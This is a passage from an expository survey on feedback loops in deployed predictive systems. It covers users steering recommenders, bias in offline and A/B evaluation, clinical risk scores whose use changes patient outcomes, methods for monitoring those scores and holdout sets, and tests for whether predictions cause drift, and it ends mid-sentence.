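People may also resist a recommender's influence. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models a person who consumes less to stop their opinion from drifting. In the model, the person's opinion returns to where it started if they keep cutting back, while a person who never reacts has the largest drift and is the most profitable for the platform.

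Changing tastes can invalidate the estimate for an item the system shows all the time. Suppose that after 1,000 showings of series A, regular viewing has raised its finishing rate from 50% to 60%. After another 1,000 showings, the running average is 55.1% with a standard error of 1.1 points. The current rate of 60% is more than four standard errors above that average. Discarding old records would help here, but not for series B, which has no new records.

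### Listeners who steer their recommendations

People can also change what they click on while their tastes stay the same. Users of a recommender often want it to learn what they like, and exaggerate their preferences to teach it faster, whereas applicants who game a lender's score want a particular decision.

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* with a music player they built. They recruited 750 people online and analysed 657 after excluding technical failures, inattentive participants and extreme values. Each person listened to two five-minute sessions of songs and could like, dislike or skip them. The software picked every song at random, so differences between groups could not come from better or worse recommendations.

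The researchers varied two things independently. They told half the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the general population's tastes. Before the second session, they told one group that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told another that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave the rest no such information.

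| What participants heard | Compared with | Change in likes and dislikes per session | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes and dislikes matter more | No information | +2.9 | 0.7 |
| Listening time matters more | No information | −3.0 | 0.7 |
| Personal recommendations will follow | Study of general tastes | +3.6 | 0.7 |

People who expected personal recommendations also skipped 3.0 more songs within five seconds and spent less time on each song. They seem to have sacrificed some enjoyment to give the algorithm more information. The evidence that people deliberately varied their listening time after hearing that it mattered was weaker and not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

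The group told about likes rated an average of 11.7 songs, about 1.8 times the 6.4 rated by the group told about listening time. The paper's summary gives the ratio as 1.9. A model fitted to the second group would badly underpredict how many songs the first group rated, although both groups heard songs from the same pool.

Participants might have done what they thought the researchers wanted. That could explain why people who heard that likes mattered used them more. It is a less natural explanation for the effect of expecting recommendations, because each person heard only one description of the study's purpose, which didn't mention any particular behaviour.

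It is less certain how often people do this outside the laboratory. One participant reported pressing "like" on a song they hated because they wanted to hear more punk, and others hid their interests by browsing privately. About 47% described steering recommendations on platforms they used, but ChatGPT classified the answers, and the share had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across ten separate sessions. The experiment also measured reactions to an explicit description of the rules, whereas people on real platforms have to work them out themselves. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes how they act on "folk theories" of what the algorithm tracks, so their behaviour may shift whenever a new theory spreads, even if the software stays the same.

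### Why replaying old logs misjudges a new recommender

Developers often test a new recommender on logged data before releasing it. They replay past visits, note what the new recommender would have shown, and score it by what users did at the time.

Selective feedback makes this test unfair. If the old recommender always showed series A, the log contains no responses to series B from those visits. Chaney and colleagues warn that such tests favour recommenders similar to the one that collected the data. For example, the research website MovieLens chooses films by matching users with similar tastes, so methods that do the same will probably do well on its widely used public datasets.

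If the old recommender made some choices at random, developers can correct for its influence on the data by weighting the visits. Suppose it showed B at random on 1% of a million visits, and viewers finished 55% of those 10,000 episodes. A new system that always shows B would have matched the old one's choice on only one visit in a hundred, so each of those visits counts 100 times. The new system's forecast finishing rate is 55%, with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points.

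The weighting assumes that people will treat B the same way under the new system, but in the log B appeared as an occasional change from A. If people tire of B when it appears every day, and only 45% finish it, the forecast is wrong by 20 standard errors. A larger log would not correct this error. Recorded traffic has a similar problem, because the other drivers were responding to a different car.

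Steering also changes what the logged actions mean. Cen and colleagues describe a platform whose new algorithm gets more likes than the old one. Users may prefer its suggestions, or they may dislike them and click "like" on anything tolerable to steer the algorithm toward something else. A replay test cannot distinguish these cases because it treats a like as a fixed response to an item.

### What random exploration repairs

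The service could keep showing the trailing series, B, on 1% of visits. At the true finishing rates, B's estimate would overtake A's after about 40 more showings of B, or roughly 4,000 visits. If B's true rate were 45%, the service would lose only one finished episode in every 2,000 visits by running this experiment.

A more targeted method, called upper confidence bound, adds a bonus to each item's estimate. The bonus is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of times the item has been shown. Once A has been shown 1,000 times and B 20 times, B's bonus is about seven times as large as A's. In simulations by Nie and colleagues, a method of this kind soon removed the bias in the estimate for the best option, while always choosing the option with the highest estimate did not. But options that the method had rejected could stay underestimated, so a developer who needs accurate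 estimates for every item has to explore more than a developer who only wants to find the best one.

When Jiang and colleagues made their perfectly informed recommender explore by adding a little random noise, users' interests became extreme faster, because the noise sometimes uncovered items whose appeal grew more quickly. Adding a lot of noise slowed the process. They found that the best protection was to keep exploring while adding new items at a steady rate, so that no item had to appear indefinitely.

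Random showings also leave the rest of the user's feed unchanged, so they measure only how people respond to an occasional episode of B in a feed dominated by A. The weighted log has the same limitation. To learn how people behave when B dominates, the service has to give some users the new recommender for an extended period.

### Experiments on users who share a training set

In a user-level experiment, or A/B test, the service randomly assigns each user to the old or the new recommender and compares the groups. Users' habits can then develop under the system being tested. But both recommenders usually learn from everyone's data, so each affects the other's results.

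Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, describe a field experiment in which a large platform showed one group of users more of its recently published content. The control group began to consume more of it too, though its algorithm had not changed. Because the platform had randomised by country to limit friends' influence on one another, the likelier cause is the training data that the two groups' algorithms shared.

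They prove that sharing data can make the worse algorithm score higher. Suppose the service compares a recommender that always shows the leading series with one that shows the trailing series 1% of the time. Alone, the first recommender can get stuck on A, with a finishing rate of 50%. In the shared test, it learns from the second recommender's exploration that B is better and shows B on every visit, for a rate of 55%. The second recommender still shows A on 1% of visits, so its rate is 54.95%. The service would conclude that exploration lowers the finishing rate and switch it off for everyone. It could then get stuck on the worse series the next time it has to choose between two.

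Sharing data can reverse the comparison when the worse algorithm explores too little, but not when it loses because it explores too much. Li, Wang and Wang therefore suggest tracking overall performance as the service assigns more users to the apparent winner. If performance falls, the apparent winner was probably relying on data from the other algorithm's exploration.

Training each algorithm on separate data would remove the problem, but each would learn from fewer records and the company would have to maintain two sets of models for every test. Alternating the whole platform between algorithms avoids splitting the data, but purchases prompted by one algorithm can occur while the other is running. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) proposes a compromise in which both algorithms use the pooled data, weighting each record by the estimated probability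 that it came from the old or the new algorithm.

None of this stops users from influencing one another. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) surveyed 100 people and found that 32 had interacted with content, or avoided doing so, to change what other people saw. If users in one group try to promote a video for everybody, their efforts will also affect the other group.

### A sleep reminder on a live platform

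Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, followed users of one of China's largest short-video platforms long enough to see whether an intervention's effect lasted. In spring 2022, 28 celebrities recorded clips for the platform telling viewers to go to sleep. For a random 10% of users, the platform raised the clips' ranking between 1 and 5 a.m. until one had appeared in the user's feed. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18% of the first group saw a clip, versus 2% of the second.

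The reminders backfired. During the eight-day campaign, the group with the boost had 14.75% higher use between 1 and 5 a.m. and 2.18% higher total use. Total use stayed 0.8 to 1.0% higher for the next six weeks, after which the difference was no longer distinguishable from zero. Night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign.

Luo and colleagues attribute this to selective feedback. They argue that the platform had been showing some users too few celebrity videos to discover that they liked them. Boosting the clip forced the platform to explore, and it then changed these users' feeds. In the following eight weeks, games made up a 3.9% larger share of their recommendations than of other users', and categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity content generally gained the most. Live streams, which the boosted ranking did not cover, gained no viewing time.

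The experiment is strong evidence that the clips increased use, but weaker evidence for the researchers' explanation. Users also became more likely to watch recommended videos of almost every kind, and the researchers cannot rule out that the clips made the platform more attractive in general. They report that celebrity recommendations rose most among users who had previously seen a moderate number of them, as their theory predicts, but the differences between users are at most about 1.5 standard errors. The standard errors for the campaign week also treat each user's eight days as independent observations. Correcting this could make them up to 2.8 times as large, though the increases in night use and total use would remain significant.

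A test that ended with the campaign would have overstated the lasting effect on total use and missed the change in later feeds. Because all users share parts of the model, the control group's feeds may also have shifted, which would make the measured effects too small. Luo and colleagues expect this bias to be limited because only a tenth of users received the boost.

### Evidence that the effects are small

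Other experiments have found much smaller effects than the simulations might suggest. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports four experiments with just under 9,000 people on an imitation of YouTube. More partisan recommendations had no detectable polarizing effect on their attitudes in the short term, though the experiments could not rule out effects from long exposure or on small, vulnerable groups. *Consensus or conflict?*, a review, finds more support for a narrowing of what people see than for complete enclosure in a bubble. Jiang and colleagues also cite a 2015 study of Facebook, which found that people's own choices limited their exposure to opposing views more than the algorithm did.

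These findings are evidence against the more dramatic predictions of runaway tastes. They are weaker evidence about calibration, which depends on what people click and watch, because people can change that without changing their political views. In Cen and colleagues' experiment, a sentence about how the algorithm worked changed how often people rated songs within five minutes. Even a temporary effect can alter a system that learns continuously. If a platform retrained every day, the six-week rise in total use after the sleep campaign would have been part of the data for about 40 rounds of training.

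## Clinical risk scores that change treatment, and how to monitor them

Doctors use risk scores to find patients whom they can protect from the predicted outcome, so a hospital usually hopes that the prediction will fail. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of hospital readmission scores, which estimate the probability that a patient who goes home will return unexpectedly, often within 30 days. A doctor who sees a high score can book an early follow-up appointment, which may prevent the return.

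### A successful score that looks inaccurate

Suppose a score gives 100 patients a 40% risk of readmission, which is correct for patients who go home without follow-up. Doctors respond to the score by booking follow-up appointments for 80 of them, which halves their risk to 20%. Sixteen of those 80 are readmitted, as are eight of the other 20, for a total of 24 instead of 40. A monitor that compares predictions with outcomes will show that the score is 16 percentage points too high, because the score helped to prevent 16 readmissions.

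If the hospital recalibrates the score to 24%, the new score is correct as long as doctors keep booking the same appointments. But if they book only for patients with a score above 30%, these patients no longer get follow-up and 40 of them return. Recalibrating again raises the score to 40%, which brings back the appointments and the apparent error. No score is correct under this booking rule, just as no forecast was correct for the candidate whose supporters stayed at home when a forecast put her ahead.

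Doctors may respond more gradually. Suppose the percentage of patients who get follow-up is always twice the score. Repeated recalibration then produces scores of 24%, 30.4% and 27.8%, and settles at about 28.6%. This score is calibrated, because 57% of patients get follow-up and 28.6% are readmitted. But it leads to almost five more readmissions per 100 patients than the original score, which looked inaccurate. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar problem, in which a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it might get a stable score of 30%, which would prompt milder treatment than the patient needs.

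The 100 patients have a 40% risk without follow-up, a 20% risk with it and a 24% risk under the hospital's current practice. A manager planning bed numbers needs the 24%, while a doctor deciding whether to book an appointment needs the other two. Nobody can say whether the score is accurate until the hospital decides which of these risks the score should estimate.

### A harmful score that looks accurate

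Doctors sometimes use a prediction to withhold treatment. They may reserve a scarce or burdensome treatment for patients with a good outlook. In small-cell lung cancer, for example, doctors use prognostic scores partly to spare patients with a poor outlook from aggressive treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows how withholding treatment this way can harm patients while the model appears to improve.

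Their example is a medical centre that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to reduce overtreatment. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, then gives radiotherapy only to patients with slow-growing tumours, who have the better prognosis. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws it from the patients who benefit from it most.

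Suppose 100 patients have fast-growing tumours and 100 have slow-growing ones. Radiotherapy raises survival from 20% to 40% for the fast-growing tumours and doesn't change it for the slow-growing ones.

| | Model's prediction | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival, slow-growing tumours | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Survival, fast-growing tumours | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| AUC | – | 0.60 | 0.71 |
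| Average squared error | – | 0.24 | 0.22 |

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a model ranks patients. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor has a higher predicted survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives 0.5. The model's AUC and squared error both improve after release, even though 20 more patients die within six months.

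A calibration check would detect this error, because the model predicts 40% survival for patients of whom only 20% survive. But if the centre refits the model to the new data, the model will predict 20% survival. Doctors will continue to withhold radiotherapy and 20% of patients will survive, so the refitted model will be calibrated and stable but will cause as much harm as before.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10%. The model predicts 9% for patients who have severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get ECMO and they die. The next model, trained on these deaths, predicts 0%. If ECMO later improves enough to save such patients,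 the hospital's records will not show it, because none of them receive it.

### What a change in AUC means

van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when a harmful model looks good in a deliberately simple setting. Patients differ in one yes-or-no feature x, such as whether a tumour grows fast, and treatment and outcome are also yes or no. Before release, doctors treated either everyone or no one. The model then gives each group a probability f(x), and doctors treat only the group whose probability is above a cutoff λ. The mix of patients stays the same.

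In this analysis, a model is self-fulfilling if its AUC after deployment is at least as high as before, and harmful if either group of patients has worse outcomes than before. Since treatment changes for only one group, the AUC rises when the two groups' outcomes move further apart, either because patients with the better prognosis improve or because the others get worse.

| Doctors now treat | Before release, doctors treated | If AUC rises, the model was | If AUC falls, the model was |
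|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good prognosis | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients with a good prognosis | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The radiotherapy model belongs in the first row. A readmission score that prompts a new kind of follow-up belongs in the last row, where a falling AUC is a good sign. A hospital that withdrew the score because its AUC had fallen would be ending a useful programme.

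In numerical experiments, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1, even with moderate treatment effects. High accuracy on past data does not rule out such harm, which depends on how treatment changes and whom the treatment helps. The researchers object that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI focuses on predictive performance and so would miss these cases.

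Real hospitals rarely fit the table, because models use many features and doctors usually treated some patients and not others before the model was introduced. The researchers recommend using the table only to judge a model that a hospital has already introduced without a proper evaluation.

### When calibration stays the same

van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model can remain calibrated after release only under narrow conditions. Suppose it was calibrated on past data and doctors now treat one group but not the other. It is still calibrated if and only if, for each group, either treatment did not change or the change made no difference to the outcome. The reason is simple. Calibration before release means that f(x) equals the group's old event rate, and calibration afterwards means that it equals the new one, so the two rates must be the same.

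They conclude that a model with unchanged calibration is useless for treatment decisions. This is right about the outcome the model predicts, but treatments also have side effects. If the medical centre had instead stopped radiotherapy for slow-growing tumours, survival would have stayed at 60% and the model would have stayed calibrated, but 100 patients would have avoided the side effects. Unchanged calibration can also hide differences within a group, for instance when a treatment helps half of the patients and harms the other half by the same amount.

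The theorem also assumes that nothing else changes. Suppose the hospital's patients become sicker, so that 67% rather than 40% would return without follow-up. Doctors again book appointments for 80 of every 100 patients, which halves those patients' risk. About 40 of the 100 return, as the old score predicts. The monitor would show near-perfect calibration, although the score underestimates the risk without follow-up by 27 points and the appointments are preventing 27 readmissions per 100 patients.

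### Measurements from hospitals

In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated how successful treatment affects the measured performance of a published hospital-record model. They altered the records as if doctors had treated more of the patients the model flagged and had prevented some of the bad outcomes. The measured AUC dropped as treatment became more common and more effective, even though the model's real predictive ability had not changed. In a separate simulation, a rise of 16 percentage points in the share of patients treated caused a relative error of about 40% in the model's measured sensitivity (the share of bad outcomes it flags).

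Doctors' behaviour can also inflate a model's measured accuracy. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) reports that an early version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospital staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, had an AUC of 0.62 when researchers counted every prediction made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The AUC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they excluded predictions made after the first sign that staff were planning treatment. Much of the apparent accuracy came from periods when staff had already responded to the patient's condition. This result is not evidence that the model influenced doctors, but a hospital that tracks only the AUC cannot distinguish that effect from doctors' influence on the model's measured accuracy.

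The best outcome data come from a sepsis alert called TREWS. According to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a five-hospital study of 6,877 patients with sepsis found that adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when staff confirmed the alert within three hours (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1 points). If faster treatment caused the whole difference, a mortality score calibrated on patients with slower responses would overpredict deaths by 3.3 points among patients with faster ones. But the study did not randomise response times, and staff may have responded faster to patients who were easier to diagnose or treat.

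A drop in accuracy after release is equally hard to interpret. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* describes a model for predicting death after surgery whose AUC was modestly lower in live use than in its original test. The original patients included some who went home the same day, while the later test covered only those who stayed in hospital. This difference could explain the drop even if treatment had not changed.

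### Three things a hospital could monitor

To separate a model's accuracy from the effects of treatment, a hospital has to estimate what would have happened to some patients under a treatment they did not receive. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), a group that includes researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, compare several ways to do this in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*. Their example is a model that estimates each patient's risk of readmission with and without a follow-up appointment.

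Suppose the model gives each of the 100 patients in the first example a 40% risk without follow-up and a 20% risk with it. Of the 80 patients who receive follow-up, 16 (20%) return, and of the other 20, eight (40%) return. Both predictions are correct, so the model no longer appears to overpredict risk.

Feng and colleagues consider three criteria for raising an alarm:

1. **Average predictive values.** The positive predictive value is the share of patients predicted to return who do return, and the negative predictive value is the share predicted to stay well who do. The causal versions ask what these shares would be if every patient with the prediction received the same treatment. The monitor checks both values for each treatment against preset minimums.
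2. **Subgroup predictive values.** The monitor checks the same shares within groups chosen in advance, such as age groups, each with its own minimums.
3. **No overconfidence in any subgroup.** For patients with any given features, the predicted risk under each treatment must not be more extreme than the true risk by more than a tolerance, such as two percentage points. A prediction above 50% must not be too high, and one below 50% must not be too low.

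The average values are the easiest to explain to doctors, but they can stay the same while one group's predictions get worse and another's improve. The overconfidence criterion is the strictest, but it misses predictions that are too close to 50%. If the model predicted a 40% risk for patients whose true risk under the same treatment was 24%, the criterion would not flag the error. When the risk of an outcome is usually below 50%, the criterion mostly detects predictions that are too low. Those errors are more dangerous if doctors give extra care to high-risk patients, but a hospital with few appointments would also want to know about predictions that are too high.

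### Ordinary care or randomised treatment

The data can come from ordinary care, where doctors choose the treatment after seeing the prediction, or from patients whose treatment the hospital randomises. In both cases, monitoring the average or subgroup values requires the same weighting as the video service's log. A patient who went without follow-up, and had a 20% chance of doing so, counts five times. In the readmission example, eight of 20 such patients returned, which the weighting scales to 40 of 100, giving the correct 40% risk without follow-up.

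| Criterion | Assumptions under ordinary care | Assumptions under randomised treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Average predictive values | Every patient could receive either treatment; no unrecorded reasons for treatment that also affect the outcome | Every patient could receive either treatment |
| Subgroup predictive values | The same | The same |
| No overconfidence | No unrecorded reasons for treatment that also affect the outcome | None |

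Under ordinary care, the first two criteria also require a preliminary study of how doctors assign treatment once they can see the predictions. The hospital then has to watch for changes in that pattern. The overconfidence criterion requires neither step, because it compares each patient's outcome with the prediction for the treatment she received.

The first assumption in the table becomes less plausible as doctors trust the model more. If they book follow-up for every patient with a high score, no one can observe how high-scoring patients would do without follow-up.

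No amount of ordinary data can confirm that doctors have no unrecorded reasons for giving or skipping follow-up. Suppose that, among 100 patients with the same records, doctors skip the appointment for 20 who have family to look after them, which the records omit. These 20 have a 20% risk without follow-up. The other 80 have a 45% risk without it and 22.5% with it, so the average risk without follow-up is still 40%. Four of the 20 return, and weighting gives an estimated average risk without follow-up of 20%, half the true figure. Among patients who get follow-up, 22.5% return when the model predicts 20%. With a tolerance of two points, the overconfidence criterion would eventually raise an alarm, although the model is correct on average for patients with these records. Randomising the appointments would have prevented both the underestimate and the false alarm.

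### Simulated alarms

Feng and colleagues compared the methods in a simulation with one new patient at each of 4,000 time points. At time 500, they moved patients' true risks under one of the two treatments 10 or 20 percentage points closer to 50%. The change affected all patients, a subgroup that the monitor tracked, or a subgroup that it didn't. They set the alarm limits to allow a false alarm in 10% of runs over all 4,000 time points.

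Each monitor added up the shortfalls in performance since every possible starting date and raised an alarm when the largest total exceeded that monitor's limit. This method, called CUSUM, can detect a lasting decline even if its start date is unknown.

Monitoring the predictive values without adjusting for treatment was the fastest method when the change affected everyone, but among the slowest in other cases. It was fastest partly because doctors' use of the model had already lowered the measured positive predictive value before any patient's underlying risk changed.

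Of the methods that allowed for treatment, the overconfidence criterion consistently detected the change best, and its advantage was greatest when the change was small or affected few patients. Whether the average or subgroup criterion came second depended on how many patients the change affected and whether the monitor tracked the right subgroup. The alarm limits, if anything, favoured the average and subgroup criteria. But every simulated change moved risks towards 50%, which makes predictions overconfident, so the simulations favoured the overconfidence criterion.

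Randomising treatment sped up detection when the change affected the risk with follow-up, which fewer patients received under ordinary care, and slowed it when the change affected the risk without follow-up. Randomisation also made the weights less extreme. If the model predicted that follow-up would raise a patient's risk by 50 points, simulated doctors booked it only 5% of the time, so each such patient who received it counted about 21 times. In the randomised version, these patients had a 27% chance of follow-up, and each one who received it counted less than four times. The overconfidence criterion does not use these weights and worked about equally well with or without randomisation.

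Feng and colleagues conclude that monitoring overconfidence under ordinary care is a reasonable choice for this model. The hospital would then not have to randomise anyone. However, the method still needs one assumption, that doctors do not base their decisions on unrecorded reasons. The simulation could not show how the method performs when this assumption fails, because the simulated doctors based their decisions only on the model's predictions.

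### Adding back the prevented outcomes

An alarm does not tell the hospital how accurate the model now is. Ansari and colleagues raise this objection to the CUSUM methods and propose a correction that estimates accuracy directly. For the readmission score, it works in these steps:

1. Estimate how much follow-up changes the risk of the patients who receive it. Here it lowers the risk by 20 points.
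2. Multiply this effect by the number of patients who receive follow-up, before and after release. Before release, no one did. Afterwards, 80 patients do, so it prevents 16 readmissions.
3. Attribute the difference between the two periods to the model, and add the prevented readmissions to the observed ones. This gives 24 + 16 = 40 among the 100 flagged patients, so the corrected positive predictive value is 40%.

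The negative predictive value needs no correction if the model affects care only through its alerts, because patients without an alert receive the same treatment as before.

In the researchers' simulations, the corrected measures stayed close to the true ones, but the method depends on a good estimate of the treatment's effect. If the hospital believed that follow-up lowers risk by only 10 points, it would add back eight readmissions instead of 16, calculate a risk of 32%, and still conclude that the score was too high. The estimate might come from a randomised trial, or from ordinary records if they include every factor that affects both treatment and outcome. The method also handles only one prediction per patient or hospital visit, so it doesn't suit a sepsis model that updates its score every 15 minutes.

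Adding "received follow-up" as an input to an ordinary prediction model does not reliably account for the effect of follow-up. Doctors choose sicker patients for follow-up, so the model may learn to associate it with higher risk. The model would then predict a higher risk for a patient because she had received follow-up, which would widen the gap between prediction and outcome.

### Withholding the score from some patients

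A hospital can avoid estimating treatment effects by keeping a holdout set, a group of patients for whom doctors do not see the score. The doctors can still order any treatment on their own judgement. The developer checks or retrains the model on these patients and uses any retrained version for everyone else.

Suppose a hospital group has 10,000 patients a year with a 40% score and withholds the score for 500 of them. If none of the 500 gets follow-up as a result, about 80 more will be readmitted, and the hospital will learn the risk without follow-up to within about four percentage points (95% confidence). Recalibrating the score to 24%, and so ending follow-up appointments for all 10,000, would have led to 1,600 extra readmissions. Withholding the score for just 100 patients would be enough to distinguish 40% from 24%, with 16 extra readmissions, though retraining a model with many features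 takes far more patients.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues calculate the best size for a holdout set by adding the harm to patients without a score to the harm from a less accurate score for everyone else. Their example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, using simulated data that resemble the original study's, the best holdout set had 10,271 women, 2.6% of the total. A second method gave 13,313, but the expected numbers of cases were almost identical, at 8,172 and 8,164, so the exact size matters little. They advise erring on the large side, because the total harm can rise faster when the set is too small than when it is too large.

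They also prove that, as the population grows, total harm eventually grows more slowly with a holdout set than it does if the hospital either never updates the score or retrains it on treated patients. The proof assumes that patients' underlying risks drift over time and that a more accurate score leads to better care. The researchers argue that no alternative can generally compete, because the records do not show how much a score influenced a doctor's decision. Ansari and colleagues' method partly answers this, because it needs only the treatment's effect and how often doctors used the treatment before and after the score's release. How well the method would work depends on what the hospital records. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, argue that most British healthcare settings lack the systems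 to record treatment in enough detail for causal methods.

A holdout set measures the risk under usual care without the score, which may differ from the risk without treatment. If doctors booked follow-up for 30 of every 100 holdout patients on their own judgement, 34% would return rather than 40%. This share may also change over time, because doctors who have seen the score for many patients may learn to recognise the kind of patient it flags and treat similar patients in the holdout set. Assigning whole hospitals to work with or without the score reduces this problem, but patients within a hospital tend to be alike, so the same number of patients provides less information.

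### Who may go without

Withholding a useful score from a holdout set of patients conflicts with doctors' normal duty to give each patient the best care they can. Trials usually rely on equipoise, meaning uncertainty among experts about which option is better. Chislett and colleagues point out that a holdout set rarely has this justification, because there is no equipoise if the score is known to help, and no reason for the hospital to use the score if it doesn't help. They make an exception for the first release, when nobody yet knows whether the score will improve care.

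Patients can be harmed whether or not there is a holdout set. Those in a holdout set lose the benefit of the score, but without one, all later patients may get a score that underestimates their risk. The dilemma is worst for serious illnesses, where going without a score and relying on a wrong one can both be dangerous.

Chislett and colleagues compare the ethics of using a holdout set with two real models. SPARRA gives Scottish family doctors a monthly estimate of each patient's risk of emergency admission over the next year. Doctors have time to act, the score is one of many things they consider, and withholding it probably does little harm, so a holdout set may be acceptable. The Epic Sepsis Model warns of an immediate threat to patients who may be too ill to give consent. Chislett and colleagues consider a holdout set there a gross violation of research ethics, even with consent. Haidar-Wehbe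 and colleagues accept that if every patient must have a score, the hospital has to use a less accurate one.

Patients who consent to go without a score probably differ from the rest, so a model trained on them may be less accurate for others. Choosing patients at random without asking them gives better data, but it takes the decision away from them and could damage trust if they found out. Randomly selecting whole hospitals or regions gives neighbours the same care, but it makes care depend on where people live.

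Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial to find out whether using a score helps patients. The trial gives the score to randomly chosen doctors or hospitals and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the others. It would have shown that the radiotherapy model was harmful, because more patients would have died where doctors used it. Comparing outcomes before and after release is less reliable, since other policies may change at the same time. Balcarcel and colleagues caution that cluster-randomised trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. A hospital system could combine a trial with the initial rollout, when doctors are most likely to be unsure whether the score helps. Chislett and colleagues cite a stepped-wedge trial in Wales of a model for predicting emergency admissions, in which clinics started using the model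 at different, randomly chosen times.

Randomising the treatment instead of the score takes a decision away from doctors, which would be unacceptable for suspected sepsis but may be reasonable for a follow-up appointment. If the hospital has only 80 appointments for 100 patients with the same score, it could assign them by lottery and measure the true risk without follow-up from the 20 patients who missed out. In the example where doctors skip patients with family support, a lottery would lead to 24 readmissions instead of 22, because doctors have information about their patients that isn't in the score. The hospital would have to decide whether a reliable check on the score is worth two extra readmissions, and it could limit the extra readmissions by running the lottery for only a few weeks each year.

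## Telling deployment effects from outside change and choosing a response

A hospital that assigns appointments by lottery can measure how treatment changes its patients' outcomes. Most operators of predictive systems have only a drift alarm, a program that warns them when recent data differ from older data. The right response depends on why the data changed, but if a tourist board gets extra visitors, for example, the alarm can't show whether they came because of the board's forecast or because of a new railway.

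### What a drift alarm can detect

Some drift alarms track a model's errors and others track only its inputs. *What Changed?* (2026) explains that neither kind identifies what has changed. Errors rise when the link between people's features and their outcomes changes, but they also rise when the model is used on people unlike those in its training data. An input alarm doesn't use outcomes, so it can't show whether that link has changed. The paper matches each type of change to a response. If the link has changed, the operator should retrain. If only the mix of people has changed, reweighting or recalibrating is enough, and retraining is wasteful and sometimes harmful. If the new people's features barely overlap with those in the training data, the operator needs new data.

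An operator can't tell the cause of a change from its type, because deployment and outside events can each produce either type. Fybish and Susnjak note that a triage system can change the mix of patients, while a readmission score that prompts follow-up changes the link between features and outcomes. To find the cause, an operator has to vary the predictions and see whether the data change in response.

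### Switching predictions back and forth

Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, present a test of this kind for systems that handle a steady stream of cases. They call it CB-PDD, for checkerboard performative drift detection. It looks for changes in who turns up. A lender could use it to find out whether approving one kind of applicant attracts more people like them:

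1. Split applicants into two groups by one feature, such as income. Predict "repays" for one group and "defaults" for the other, whatever the model would have predicted.
2. After a fixed number of applicants, such as 1,000, swap the two predictions, and keep swapping.
3. For each of the two predictions, compare the first 100 applicants in each period with the last 100. Record how the share of correct predictions and the share of incorrect ones changed.
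4. At the end, test whether the two sets of changes differ by more than chance would explain.

The swapping separates the causes. After a swap, the mix of applicants keeps moving in the same direction if incomes in the region are rising, but reverses direction if applicants are responding to the predictions.

The researchers ran CB-PDD on simulated streams of 100,000 cases, with 50 streams for each setting. When people responded by staying away, the test detected a fairly strong response every time, a response a tenth as strong half of the time, and one a hundredth as strong in only 4% of runs. The false alarm rate ranged from 0 to 20% across the experiments, although the researchers describe false alarms as rare. At their 1% significance threshold, it should have been about 1% for each of the two outcomes. A single alarm is therefore weaker evidence than the threshold implies.

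They also tried two standard drift detectors. ADWIN, which monitors the incoming data for changes, detected people's responses to a simple model more reliably than CB-PDD did, but it would have raised the same alarm for an outside change. DDM, which tracks increases in the error rate, detected nothing because the feedback didn't raise the model's error rate and sometimes lowered it.

CB-PDD became noticeably less sensitive when a simple deployed model handled even a quarter of the cases, because the model soon pushed the data into a stable state, after which there was no drift to detect. An operator who tests for drift only after the data has settled may wrongly conclude that the system has no influence.

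CB-PDD failed completely on credit card records in which only 0.172% of transactions were fraudulent. The researchers simulated people's responses in every experiment because they knew of no real dataset with a confirmed effect. The test also requires deliberately wrong predictions, so a lender using it would have to approve some people it expects to default.

### Assigning predictions at random

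A prediction can also change the outcome of the person who receives it, as when a prediction of default leads to a higher interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a test for this that an operator can run before releasing a model. For each person, the operator chooses between the two possible predictions by coin toss, acts on the chosen one, and records the outcome. A chi-squared test then checks whether the proportions of outcomes differ between the two groups. Comparing people whom an existing model rated high and low would not work, because the model rated them differently based on differences that already existed.

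The paper gives a formula for the number of people needed in each group. If a and b are the outcome rates after the two predictions, then

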